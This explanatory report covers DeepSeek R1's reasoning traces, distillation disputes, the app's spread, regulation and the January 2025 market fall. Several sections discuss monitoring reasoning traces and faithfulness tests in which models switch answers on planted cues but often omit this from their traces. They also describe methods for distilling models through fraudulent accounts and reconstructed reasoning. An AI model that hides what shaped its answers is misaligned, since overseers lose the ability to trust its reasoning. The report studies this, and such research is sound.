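When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it explained why it hid the model's raw reasoning trace from users. It wanted to read the trace for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. That only works if the model writes freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the trace to follow company policy or please users. Without that training, the trace might contain things the company did not want customers to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, without elaborating. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

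DeepSeek's experience partly supports this argument. The company polished R1's example traces to please users, which is what OpenAI wanted to avoid. DeepSeek's own safety tests also found harmful material in traces whose final answers left it out. But only the company that hides a trace can monitor it, so outsiders have to trust its account of what it finds.

OpenAI's argument also depended on the trace being "faithful and legible". Outsiders could check both properties on R1, which they could not do on o1, a model of about the same ability.

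### How R1's traces are built

Marjanović and colleagues, most of them at the Mila institute and McGill University in Montreal, queried R1 through a commercial API and saved the traces. They found that a typical trace has four parts, in which R1 restates the problem, works through to a first answer, reviews that answer in one or more "reconstruction" cycles, and commits to a final answer. The researchers had GPT-4o label 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and checked its labels by hand. The opening and closing parts were each about the same length on every task. Longer traces mainly had more reconstruction cycles.

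Many of those cycles added nothing. One question asked in how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. R1 first treated the three as a single block, which gives 5! = 120 arrangements, times 6 orders within the block, for the correct answer of 720. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240, returned to that idea in its thirteenth cycle, and had reached 480 by its twentieth. The researchers call this habit "rumination". They measured it by the share of five-word sequences that a trace repeats, and found that the share rose with the difficulty of the problem.

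They also tested whether longer reasoning gives better answers. R1 attempted each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems fifty times, and they sorted the attempts at each problem into five groups by length. Overall, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Accuracy followed the same pattern when R1 multiplied numbers with 7 to 11 digits. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always failed above 12.

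These comparisons are between attempts at the same problem, or at problems of similar size, so they rule out the explanation that long traces simply belong to harder problems. They do not prove that length causes mistakes, because a model that has made a mistake will probably also keep writing. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two ways a long trace could end in a wrong answer. R1 may never find the right approach and eventually give up, or it may find the right answer and then reject it.

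Researchers tested the effect of length more directly by cutting R1's reasoning short. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens of reasoning when not interrupted. The researchers could nearly halve its output without much loss of accuracy. At least on easy questions, much of the reasoning users saw made little difference to the answer.

In other cases the trace contained something useful that the answer did not. The researchers tested R1 and V3 on 100 factual questions, each with a passage containing a false answer. Both models repeated the false answer 78 per cent of the time, so from the answers alone they look equally easy to mislead. In one of R1's traces, however, a reader would see a reason to distrust the answer. The passage said that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo, and R1 wrote that Oslo lies at about 60 degrees north and the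 circle at about 66, but then went along with the passage anyway.

### Whether the traces mention what changed the answer

A readable trace can still leave out what led to the answer. This is hard to test because nobody can determine the real causes of an answer from a model's weights. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, avoided this problem by introducing a cause themselves.

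They asked a model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and then asked it again with a cue added, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to D, the cue had probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention this. A second model then judged whether the trace described the cue as an influence; simply repeating the cue did not count. Reasoning models switched in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 5 per cent from random variation, so a few of the switches must have been due to chance.

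The table gives the share of switched answers in which the trace disclosed the cue's influence, for R1 and for the best non-reasoning model on each cue.

| Cue | R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| A black square next to one option, as in earlier examples | 25% | 3% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% |
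| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% |

V3 mentioned the professor's influence only 7 per cent of the time. R1 disclosed such influence far more often than V3, but on four of these five cues it still left the influence out more than half the time.

Chua and Evans think the training of ordinary chat models may explain why R1 admits to following a cue more often than they do. DeepSeek mostly rewarded R1 for correct final answers, regardless of what the trace contained. Ordinary models learn from reward models that score the whole text, including the reasoning, and a reader who doesn't know that the cue changed the answer may prefer a confident argument to an admission of having followed a professor's suggestion. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model, it strongly favored responses that hid the cue. They call this evidence indirect because they couldn't test the reward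 models that companies use in training. The result fits OpenAI's argument for not training models on what their raw reasoning contains.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8 per cent of the time. Rates for the other models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and the highest was for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a later DeepSeek model.

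The gap between Young's figure for R1 and those in the table shows how much the result depends on the test. The kind of hint and the method of judging both matter. Young applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. R1's faithfulness therefore cannot be described by a single percentage.

Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Answers are much shorter than traces, so a lower figure is expected, but someone who saw only the answers would still have missed most of the acknowledgements.

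R1's traces are better evidence of the influences they mention than of the absence of others. If R1 writes that it is following the professor, the professor's opinion very likely mattered, but a hint may still have decided the answer when the trace contains only ordinary-looking arguments. Users may overlook this limitation. Mercer and colleagues noted in February 2025 that R1's traces were often full of self-doubt while its answers sounded overly confident, and that this made the model seem more honest and led users to trust it more. The hint tests provide no evidence that a hesitant tone makes a trace more complete.

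### Why a trace teaches a smaller model more than an answer

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to predict each token of a larger model's text from the tokens before it. If the question is *q* and the text has *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token that the larger model actually wrote. The loss is small when the student finds each next token likely.

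If the training text is only the answer to the robe problem, "3", the student has one token to learn from and must get from the question to the answer in a single step. It can do this by memorising the pair, which doesn't help with the next question. With the trace, it has a few hundred tokens to predict, each a small step from the last, such as going from "half of 2 is 1" to "2 plus 1 is 3". It also practises restating a problem and checking a result, which it can use on other problems.

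The difference is much greater for contest problems. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, but R1's reasoning on contest problems averaged thousands of tokens. At R1's launch price, 100,000 such solutions would have cost about $1,900. DeepSeek's own small models had shown that the method worked, and other groups were soon building public datasets from R1's traces.

Longer training text does not always produce a better student model. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a trace may contain little more than the conclusion, or may reason in a way that the student struggles to learn. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), distillation can also teach a small model to write long and unnecessary reasoning, so a student of R1 might well inherit its rumination.

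### OpenAI shows more of its reasoning

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1. It gave free ChatGPT users their first access to OpenAI's reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025). Paying Plus subscribers got 150 queries a day. Mercer and colleagues wrote at about this time that pressure was growing on OpenAI to let users see the reasoning tokens as well.

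In February OpenAI changed how o3-mini displayed its reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reported that free and paid users would get an "updated chain of thought". The new display looked more like R1's but was still a summary. iClarified reported that o3-mini first reasoned freely, then in an extra step reviewed the raw trace, removed unsafe content and organised the rest into a more detailed account.

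OpenAI said the change would make the model's thinking easier to follow. Given the timing, competition from R1 was probably another reason, though OpenAI did not say so. The company made this concession to users but kept the raw reasoning text private, which also kept competitors from training on it.

### The distillation accusations

On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of this. Mercer and colleagues, writing a few days later, had seen no confirmation of the claim.

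During the peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Gibney reported in September 2025. Its researchers acknowledged that the base model would have picked up any AI-generated text on the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure, but he thought DeepSeek probably had not needed OpenAI's examples because other laboratories had got good results with DeepSeek's recipe.

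OpenAI's accusation covered its models in general, while DeepSeek's denial covered only the reasoning examples used for R1. OpenAI had never shown o1's raw traces, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them through the API. It could have collected o1's final answers or the output of ordinary models such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek has not released the full training data, which would settle the matter. The claim that R1's reasoning came from OpenAI looks weak, but whether DeepSeek deliberately used any OpenAI output remains disputed.

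A year later Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made a more detailed accusation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it alleged that three Chinese firms had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the firms had used resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts.

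DeepSeek's alleged share is about 1 per cent of the total, but it is equal in number to nearly a fifth of the 800,000 examples in the main supervised stage of R1's training. Anthropic did not date these exchanges or connect them with R1. It said that some prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that it served as a reward model. Others asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce a usable trace even if the original stayed hidden. Anthropic said that Moonshot had also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

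These are allegations, and Fortune (2026) reported them as such. Anthropic said it had identified each firm "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical indicators, in some cases with corroboration from industry partners. Outsiders cannot check those records because they are private. Anthropic also competes with all three companies, and it used the post to argue for the American chip export controls it supports. It described distillation itself as widely used and legitimate, and noted that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. Its complaint was about false accounts and breaches of its terms.

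### What developers showed in 2026

Hiding the reasoning trace makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers had a model write plausible reasoning for finished answers. Student models trained on this invented reasoning did better than those trained on answers alone, and sometimes better than those trained on the original traces, though results on code were weaker. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, still regards the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved.

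A developer could also show a rewritten trace that people can follow but that teaches a student model less. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tests this approach by training student models of up to 32 billion parameters on original and rewritten traces and comparing their scores in mathematics, programming and science. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for customers.

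In April 2026, DeepSeek's API documentation still said users could view, display and distill the full trace. The API allowed replies of up to 64,000 tokens, including the trace. Several other developers had also made raw reasoning available. Marjanović and colleagues list Google's Gemini 2.5, whose weights are private, as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI showed raw traces for gpt-oss but only summaries for o3-mini.

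The reasoning traces of the most capable American models were still hidden in October 2026. The *TraceForge* experiments used Qwen3.8-Max's own answers and traces. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL, they used the models' answers with synthetic traces in place of the hidden reasoning.

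## From specialist news to the top of the App Store, 20 to 27 January

Specialists noticed R1 within hours. The newsletter AI News went through 433 X accounts, 7 Reddit forums and 34 Discord chat servers for its 20 January issue, *DeepSeek R1*, and its editors wrote that their sources "could not take their eyes off" the release. On LocalLlama, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, one post about the new weights drew 226 comments. Another, which drew 237, described R1 as offering o1's performance at about a fiftieth of the cost.

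The figure of one-fiftieth overstated R1's price advantage over o1. OpenAI charged 60 dollars per million output tokens and 15 dollars per million new input tokens for o1, about 27 times the prices for R1. The ratio passed fifty only for cached input, which cost 7.50 dollars per million tokens with o1. Human Progress' *China's cheap, open AI model DeepSeek thrills scientists*, an extract from a news story in *Nature*, gives a closer figure of about one-thirtieth. It also reports that R1 matched o1 in initial tests on certain chemistry, mathematics and coding tasks.

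Outside these circles R1 got little notice at first, probably partly because it came out on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. The New York Times' *Why DeepSeek Could Change What Silicon Valley Believes About A.I*, a column from the following week, recalls that the R1 paper caused no immediate alarm and that researchers needed a few days to digest its claims. The Chinese government paid attention sooner. Jiang notes that Liang met Premier Li Qiang the week of the release.

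### The general press and the weekend

General newspapers first covered DeepSeek for V3, the model it released in December. *How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley giants* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star on 24 January, is almost entirely about V3. It compares DeepSeek's 2,000 chips with the 16,000 or more that leading companies used, and its spending of 6 million dollars with roughly ten times as much at Meta. It mentions R1 only in passing, as an "impressive reasoning model" released that month. One of the photographs dates from 15 January, so the Times was working on the story before R1 came out.

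The article also said that DeepSeek made no consumer products, but its app had by then been in the US App Store for two weeks. In *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*, a post dated the same day from the app-data firm Appfigures, Ariel estimated that people had downloaded the app more than a million times.

The tone changed between Friday 24 and Sunday 26 January. On Friday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who was advising Trump, posted on X that R1 was one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen. On Sunday the Wall Street Journal reported on Silicon Valley's admiration for DeepSeek's programmers, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI app DeepSeek tops Apple App Store’s free downloads*. The same day, Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Metz's New York Times article,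 *What to Know About DeepSeek and How It Is Upending A.I*, mentions that post near the top. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, also dated the build-up to "the last 72 hours".

Sources disagree about whether the app reached first place on Sunday or Monday. Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play* gives Sunday 26 January and adds that the app had been 31st a couple of days earlier. The newspaper Dawn and the app-data firm Sensor Tower give Monday 27 January. Ariel still had it second, behind ChatGPT, "as of Sunday". Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) is time-stamped 08:21 UTC on Monday, 3:21 a.m. in New York, so the app most likely took the lead late on Sunday evening in the United States, when it was already Monday in Asia. On Google Play it climbed from 133rd on 24 January to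 14th on Monday and first on Tuesday.

By Monday many journalists were explaining who DeepSeek was. Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China's DeepSeek*, described it as a start-up "just over a year old", and SBS's *What is DeepSeek* and Metz's article also introduced the company. Trump told House Republicans in Miami that the news was a "wakeup call" for American industry, and that it was positive if it was accurate because companies would spend less for the same result, according to GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025). That afternoon, Goldman (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that Meta had reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek's methods.

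### How many people downloaded it

The chart positions are reliable because anyone could look them up, but the download figures are all estimates by companies that sell app data, and the estimates differ widely.

Appfigures put total downloads at just over a million on about 24 January and at 2.6 million on the morning of 27 January. Tech.co's *First Apple and Now Google*, written after the app had also reached first place on Google Play, gives 1.2 million downloads there and nearly two million from Apple, but adds that a label in the store suggested closer to five million. Sensor Tower's estimate is much higher. Lee (2025), in *MMM*, a post on the firm's blog, reports more than 23 million downloads in the app's first 19 days, which ended on about 28 January. ChatGPT's app had fewer than half as many in its first 19 days.

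Cut-off dates a day or two apart cannot explain a sevenfold difference, even with downloads growing this fast. The store label suggests that Appfigures's count was too low, but it doesn't confirm Sensor Tower's. The worldwide total at the end of January was probably between 5 million and 23 million.

Despite its popularity, the app had reached only a small share of Americans. Ariel estimated about 99,000 American iPhone downloads by Thursday 23 January, and Lee later counted about 2 million American downloads in all, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the population. Charts of top apps mainly reflect how fast people are downloading an app at that moment, so the leading app can have far fewer users than the one in second place. Reuven Cohen, an AI consultant in Toronto, told Goldman that OpenAI's was still the most used platform "by orders of magnitude".

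Much of the demand came from outside the United States. In Ariel's figures, China accounted for 35 per cent of iPhone downloads and the United States for 15 per cent, while Algeria and Egypt led on Google Play. In Lee's later figures the distribution was more even, with China at 11 per cent and India, France and the United States at 7 per cent each.

In both firms' data, most of the growth came after R1's release. More than 80 per cent of the downloads up to 27 January came in the previous seven days, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Economy Middle East. Lee reports that average daily users in the week of 22 to 28 January were more than eight times the previous week's, and that visits to DeepSeek's website rose by 650 per cent. ChatGPT's daily users fell by only 1 per cent, so most people who tried DeepSeek seem to have kept using ChatGPT.

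Which model these people used is less clear, because the store description still credited V3 and the app ran R1 only in DeepThink mode. Tech.co wrote that R1 had topped the charts, but it also gave V3's launch date as 20 January, almost four weeks late. No published figure shows how many users turned DeepThink on.

### What the app added to the published weights

On release day, R1's weights alone were of little use to an individual, even one as skilled as Simon Willison. In *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, Willison (2025) wrote that his laptop had 64 gigabytes of memory and could run models of up to about 50 gigabytes, but R1 took up more than 650. He instead downloaded an 8.5-gigabyte compressed version of one of the six distilled models and asked it for a joke about a pelican and a walrus who run a tea room. The model wrote 20 paragraphs of reasoning, which he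 found fascinating, and then a joke that he called awful.

Even smaller versions were available, including one of 1.28 gigabytes that ran inside a web browser. However, the model DeepSeek compared with o1 was the full R1, not a distilled version. Willison pointed readers who wanted to try full R1 without a server to DeepSeek's website, where they needed only an account and the DeepThink button. They could register with a Google login, an email address or a Chinese phone number.

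The website and app made R1 available to people who could not run it themselves and did not write software that called an API. DeepSeek charged them nothing and, according to Jiang, set no limit on use. For most of the public, the free service mattered more than the weights, which affected them only indirectly, through what companies and researchers later did with them.

The app was convenient, but it sent everything users typed to DeepSeek's servers, whereas people who ran the weights on their own machines sent the company nothing. Relying on the service also exposed users to outages, data leaks and regulatory action, all of which later occurred.

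### The discussion on Bluesky

App data show when people installed DeepSeek but not how they heard about it. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) of the University of Colorado Boulder studied this on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*. They followed 17 communities of 277 to 3,535 members, six related to AI and eleven based on academic disciplines. They found members through "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers interested in a subject.

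The researchers collected every post by these users that contained "deepseek" or "deep seek" between 1 January and 1 March 2025. They counted a user as active for 24 hours after each such post. They then fitted a model from epidemiology, in which people who have not yet joined a discussion can start for two reasons. Either accounts they follow are already discussing the subject, or they heard about it elsewhere, for example in a newspaper. The rate at which such a user becomes active is

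rate = *β* × *e* + *μ*

where *e* is the number of active accounts the user follows, *β* is the strength of spread between users and *μ* is the rate of direct response to outside news.

To separate the two, the researchers estimated *μ* for 27 January from users who followed nobody active at the time, because those users could not have picked the subject up from an account they followed. They compared this with a background value from a quiet period. Then they adjusted *β* until the model reproduced the observed rise and fall in activity. They summarised the strength of the spread as

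*R*₀ = (*β* / *γ*) × *λ*

Here *γ* is the rate at which active users drop out, and *λ* measures how strongly the follower network can amplify a discussion. If *R*₀ is above 1, a discussion can grow by passing from user to user, while below 1 it dies away unless outside news keeps it going.

The table covers the eleven groups that had enough repeated posting for a reliable estimate. The direct response is *μ* on 27 January divided by its background value.

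| Group | Members | Posted about DeepSeek | Direct response | *R*₀ at the peak | Days from 27 January to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, general | 1,322 | 21.1% | 52× | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Activists for AI | 349 | 19.8% | 112× | 1.81 | 2.9 |
| Activists against AI | 588 | 16.0% | 110× | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% | 19× | 1.37 | 1.6 |
| Computer science | 2,822 | 9.7% | 78× | 1.46 | 1.5 |
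| Engineering | 2,411 | 7.3% | 116× | 1.27 | 1.5 |
| Economics | 3,302 | 5.1% | 342× | 1.03 | 1.3 |
| Political science | 3,060 | 4.0% | 110× | 1.28 | 1.3 |
| Public health | 3,535 | 3.2% | 147× | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2,486 | 2.7% | 505× | 1.40 | 1.5 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2,460 | 2.0% | 76× | 0.74 | 1.5 |

In the other six groups, between 0.4 and 4.3 per cent of members took part. The lowest rate was in marine biology, where about four people took part.

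Only the AI research, general AI, computer science and engineering groups showed a small rise in activity soon after 20 January. Activity in groups further from the subject stayed largely flat until 27 January, and nearly all of those in the table peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days later. R1 had been free to use for a week and DeepSeek released no better version on the 27th, so the larger burst was a response to news coverage and the app's success.

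Even the AI researchers were most active after 27 January, like everyone else. This seems inconsistent with AI News, whose sources on X, Reddit and Discord talked about little besides R1 on 20 January. Many of the practitioners who followed releases most closely may have discussed it elsewhere.

Users' direct response to the news was largely unrelated to how much the discussion spread between them. Activists for and against AI reacted almost equally strongly, but the discussion then spread further among supporters and peaked more than a day later. Computer scientists and geneticists also had similar direct responses, but the discussion grew among the computer scientists and died away among the geneticists, even though the geneticists' network was more densely connected.

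The direct-response figures are ratios to what was normal for each group. AI researchers have the lowest ratio, at 19, probably because they had been posting about DeepSeek before the news broke. Sociologists have the highest, at 505, but fewer than 3 per cent of them posted. A high ratio is a sign that the subject was new to a group, but it is a poor measure of how many members cared.

The roughly constant delay of a day and a half is also less informative than it looks. A user counts as active for 24 hours after posting, so the number of active users peaks later than posting does. If the count starts at midnight on 27 January, a peak at 1.5 days reflects posts from midday on the 27th to midday on the 28th. Most people may have posted on the day they heard the news.

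Huynh and colleagues used app rankings, the stock market and press coverage to set 27 January as the date of the outside shock in their model. Because they set the date independently of the posts, they could not pick whichever day suited the model. But the model allows only one outside shock, so it counts any direct reaction to the 20 January release as spread between users, which may make the specialist groups look more contagious than they were. The researchers say a model with several shocks would separate these effects. They also report that their model overestimates the number of participants in the general AI group by a factor of 2.39 because it treats people who return to the discussion as newcomers.

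The data also cover only one network, Bluesky, and starter packs favour prominent accounts with many followers. A keyword search misses posts that discuss "the Chinese model" without naming it, and it counts complaints and jokes the same as serious discussion. The researchers picked DeepSeek because it had produced a sharp burst of posts in many groups at once, so their findings may not apply to more ordinary releases. In their data from January 2025 to August 2026, DeepSeek has the highest weekly peak of the five model families they tracked, after which posts about it fell to a low, flat level.

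### Outages and an exposed database

On Monday, the day its app reached the top of the App Store, DeepSeek had problems with its API and website logins. SBS reported that the outages were the company's longest in about 90 days. DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations, blaming "large-scale malicious attacks", and said existing users could log in as usual. A sudden surge of new users can cause some of the same problems, and outsiders could not tell how much each contributed.

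Two days later, on 29 January, the cloud-security company Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret API keys. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. It is unknown whether anyone else had copied the contents by then.

The leak resulted from an ordinary mistake in running an online service and was unrelated to R1's capabilities. It mattered more than it would have a month earlier because millions of new users had just started typing into the service. It did not affect people running the weights on their own machines.

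### Restrictions on the service and on the weights

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act, asking DeepSeek on 28 January which personal data it collected, why, and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores.

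South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced on 17 February that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads of its app in the country while it changed its data handling to comply with Korean law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Downloads resumed at the end of that month.

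Australia and the Czech Republic restricted DeepSeek in government but not for private users. On 4 February, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration in July, after its cyber-security agency warned that the Chinese state could obtain data from DeepSeek's servers.

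| Country | Start | What the measure restricted | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Processing of users' data | The public |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | New downloads of the app, until late April | New users |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | DeepSeek's products and services on government systems | Government bodies |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | DeepSeek's products in the state administration | Government bodies |

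In all four countries, the authorities mainly worried about what happened to data that users sent to DeepSeek. That concern largely disappears if a hospital or ministry runs R1 on its own servers, because the data never reach the company. Other risks remain, such as biased answers or the weak resistance to jailbreaks that DeepSeek itself measured.

None of these measures stopped people from downloading the weights, and a later ban could not have recalled existing copies. A regulator can make a company withdraw an app within days, as Italy and South Korea showed, but the last chance to keep the weights from spreading was before DeepSeek published them on 20 January, a week before most people had heard of the company.

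## The share-price fall of 27 January and what investors thought they had learned

Share prices fell on the same Monday that the DeepSeek app reached the top of the App Store, and much of that day's news covered both. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, closed 17.0 per cent below its Friday price. It lost about 589 billion dollars of market value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* puts the loss across all companies at about 1 trillion dollars, so Nvidia accounted for more than half.

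Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, collected price changes for a range of companies and indices. SOX is an index of semiconductor companies, and the "DS World" indices cover companies worldwide.

| Share or index | Change, 24 to 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| DS World Semiconductors | −12.0% |
| SOX | −9.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% |
| DS World Technology | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
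| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| DS World, all sectors | −0.9% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Shares in other suppliers to the AI industry fell too. The chip designer Broadcom fell 17 per cent and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, fell 7 per cent, according to a CNBC report relayed by HotNews.ro in *Ce s-a întâmplat cu DeepSeek, numele care șoca Silicon Valley*. Utilities also fell (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*), presumably because investors had expected data centres to buy a lot of electricity.

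### What an event window can attribute

Taboga measures price changes over an event window that runs from the close of trading on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Markets were shut over the weekend, so the figures cover a single trading day and exclude any movement during Friday's session.

Researchers often try to remove the part of a price change that would have happened anyway. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from what it actually did:

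abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's return, and *α* and *β* are estimated from past returns. Suppose Nvidia had an *α* of zero and a *β* of 2, so it usually moved twice as far as the market. With the S&P 500 down 1.5 per cent, the expected fall would be 3 per cent, and the abnormal return would be −17 + 3 = −14 per cent. This correction is flawed because Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500 and the DeepSeek news also pulled down the index.

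Taboga makes no such adjustment and does not present the figures as causal estimates. They include the effect of everything investors learned between Friday evening and Monday evening. He names one source of confounding news for January 2025, the earnings season, when companies publish quarterly results and investors revise their forecasts. Such news could have made the fall larger or smaller, so DeepSeek's effect could have been less or more than 17 per cent.

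Averaging over many releases, rather than studying one, can reduce the problem. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) does this for 47 model releases, 23 with open weights and 24 without, using the 15 trading days on either side of each. Unrelated news should then roughly cancel out, provided that companies do not time their releases to coincide with it. The paper found that long-term US bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Its results for shares were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

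News about DeepSeek very likely caused most of the fall in chip shares. Earnings season does not easily explain why chipmakers lost a tenth of their value while Meta gained, and Nvidia did not publish its own results until late February. The price movements do not show which news about DeepSeek caused the fall, or how much of the selling came from people who believed the news. Dataconomy's *China's 20x cheaper AI just triggered a tech stock meltdown* (2025) quotes a dealer at a Japanese brokerage who said that some clients were using DeepSeek as an excuse to take profits on shares that had done well.

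### The argument for selling

Gard (2025), in *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*, wrote that afternoon that investors were hastily revising their assumptions about the cost of AI and the demand for semiconductors. They reasoned roughly that DeepSeek had matched the best American reasoning model on weaker chips and for less than 6 million dollars, so other companies could do the same with far fewer chips than they had planned to buy. Investors concluded that forecasts of Nvidia's sales, and the data-centre budgets behind them, were too high.

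The claim about quality was mostly sound. R1 matched o1 in contest mathematics and programming, and was somewhat behind elsewhere. But cheap reasoning models were not new. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month earlier, at a lower price than R1's, without causing comparable alarm. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Google's model beat R1 on the reported benchmarks, though Google had released results for only three.

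Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, recall a different fear among some investors, that DeepSeek's low prices would turn AI models into a commodity and leave little profit for anyone who sold them. That should have hurt companies that own models more than chipmakers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed, so they had no share price to check. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, fell by 2.1 per cent, an eighth of Nvidia's fall. Alphabet lost more, but Meta, which also developed its own models, rose. Prices moved mainly as if investors expected lower spending on chips.

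Cheaper AI should also help the companies that use it. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, compared American companies by how much they stood to use generative AI. Over the event window, companies with high exposure earned abnormal returns 1.2 per cent above those of companies with low exposure. The effect was stronger for companies that were short of finance or had confidential information to protect, which fits the idea that they valued a cheap model they could run themselves. The gain was small next to the fall in chip shares, but it was spread over many more companies.

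### What DeepSeek had spent

The figure of less than 6 million dollars covered only V3's final training run, as DeepSeek (2024) had said in the model's technical report. R1's own cost of 294,000 dollars was not yet public, so investors were combining R1's test scores with V3's cost. This had some basis, since DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, but the figure left out all the earlier research and experiments.

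The figure is plausible within its limits. DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU hours for each trillion tokens of training text, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 2.66 million GPU hours for pre-training, over about 54 days. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the total with general formulas for the computation a model of a given size needs. The formulas predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for the whole run. The paper's cost estimate is only 2.9 million dollars because it uses a lower price for computation than DeepSeek did. V3 therefore needed about as much computation as one would expect for a model of its size and design.

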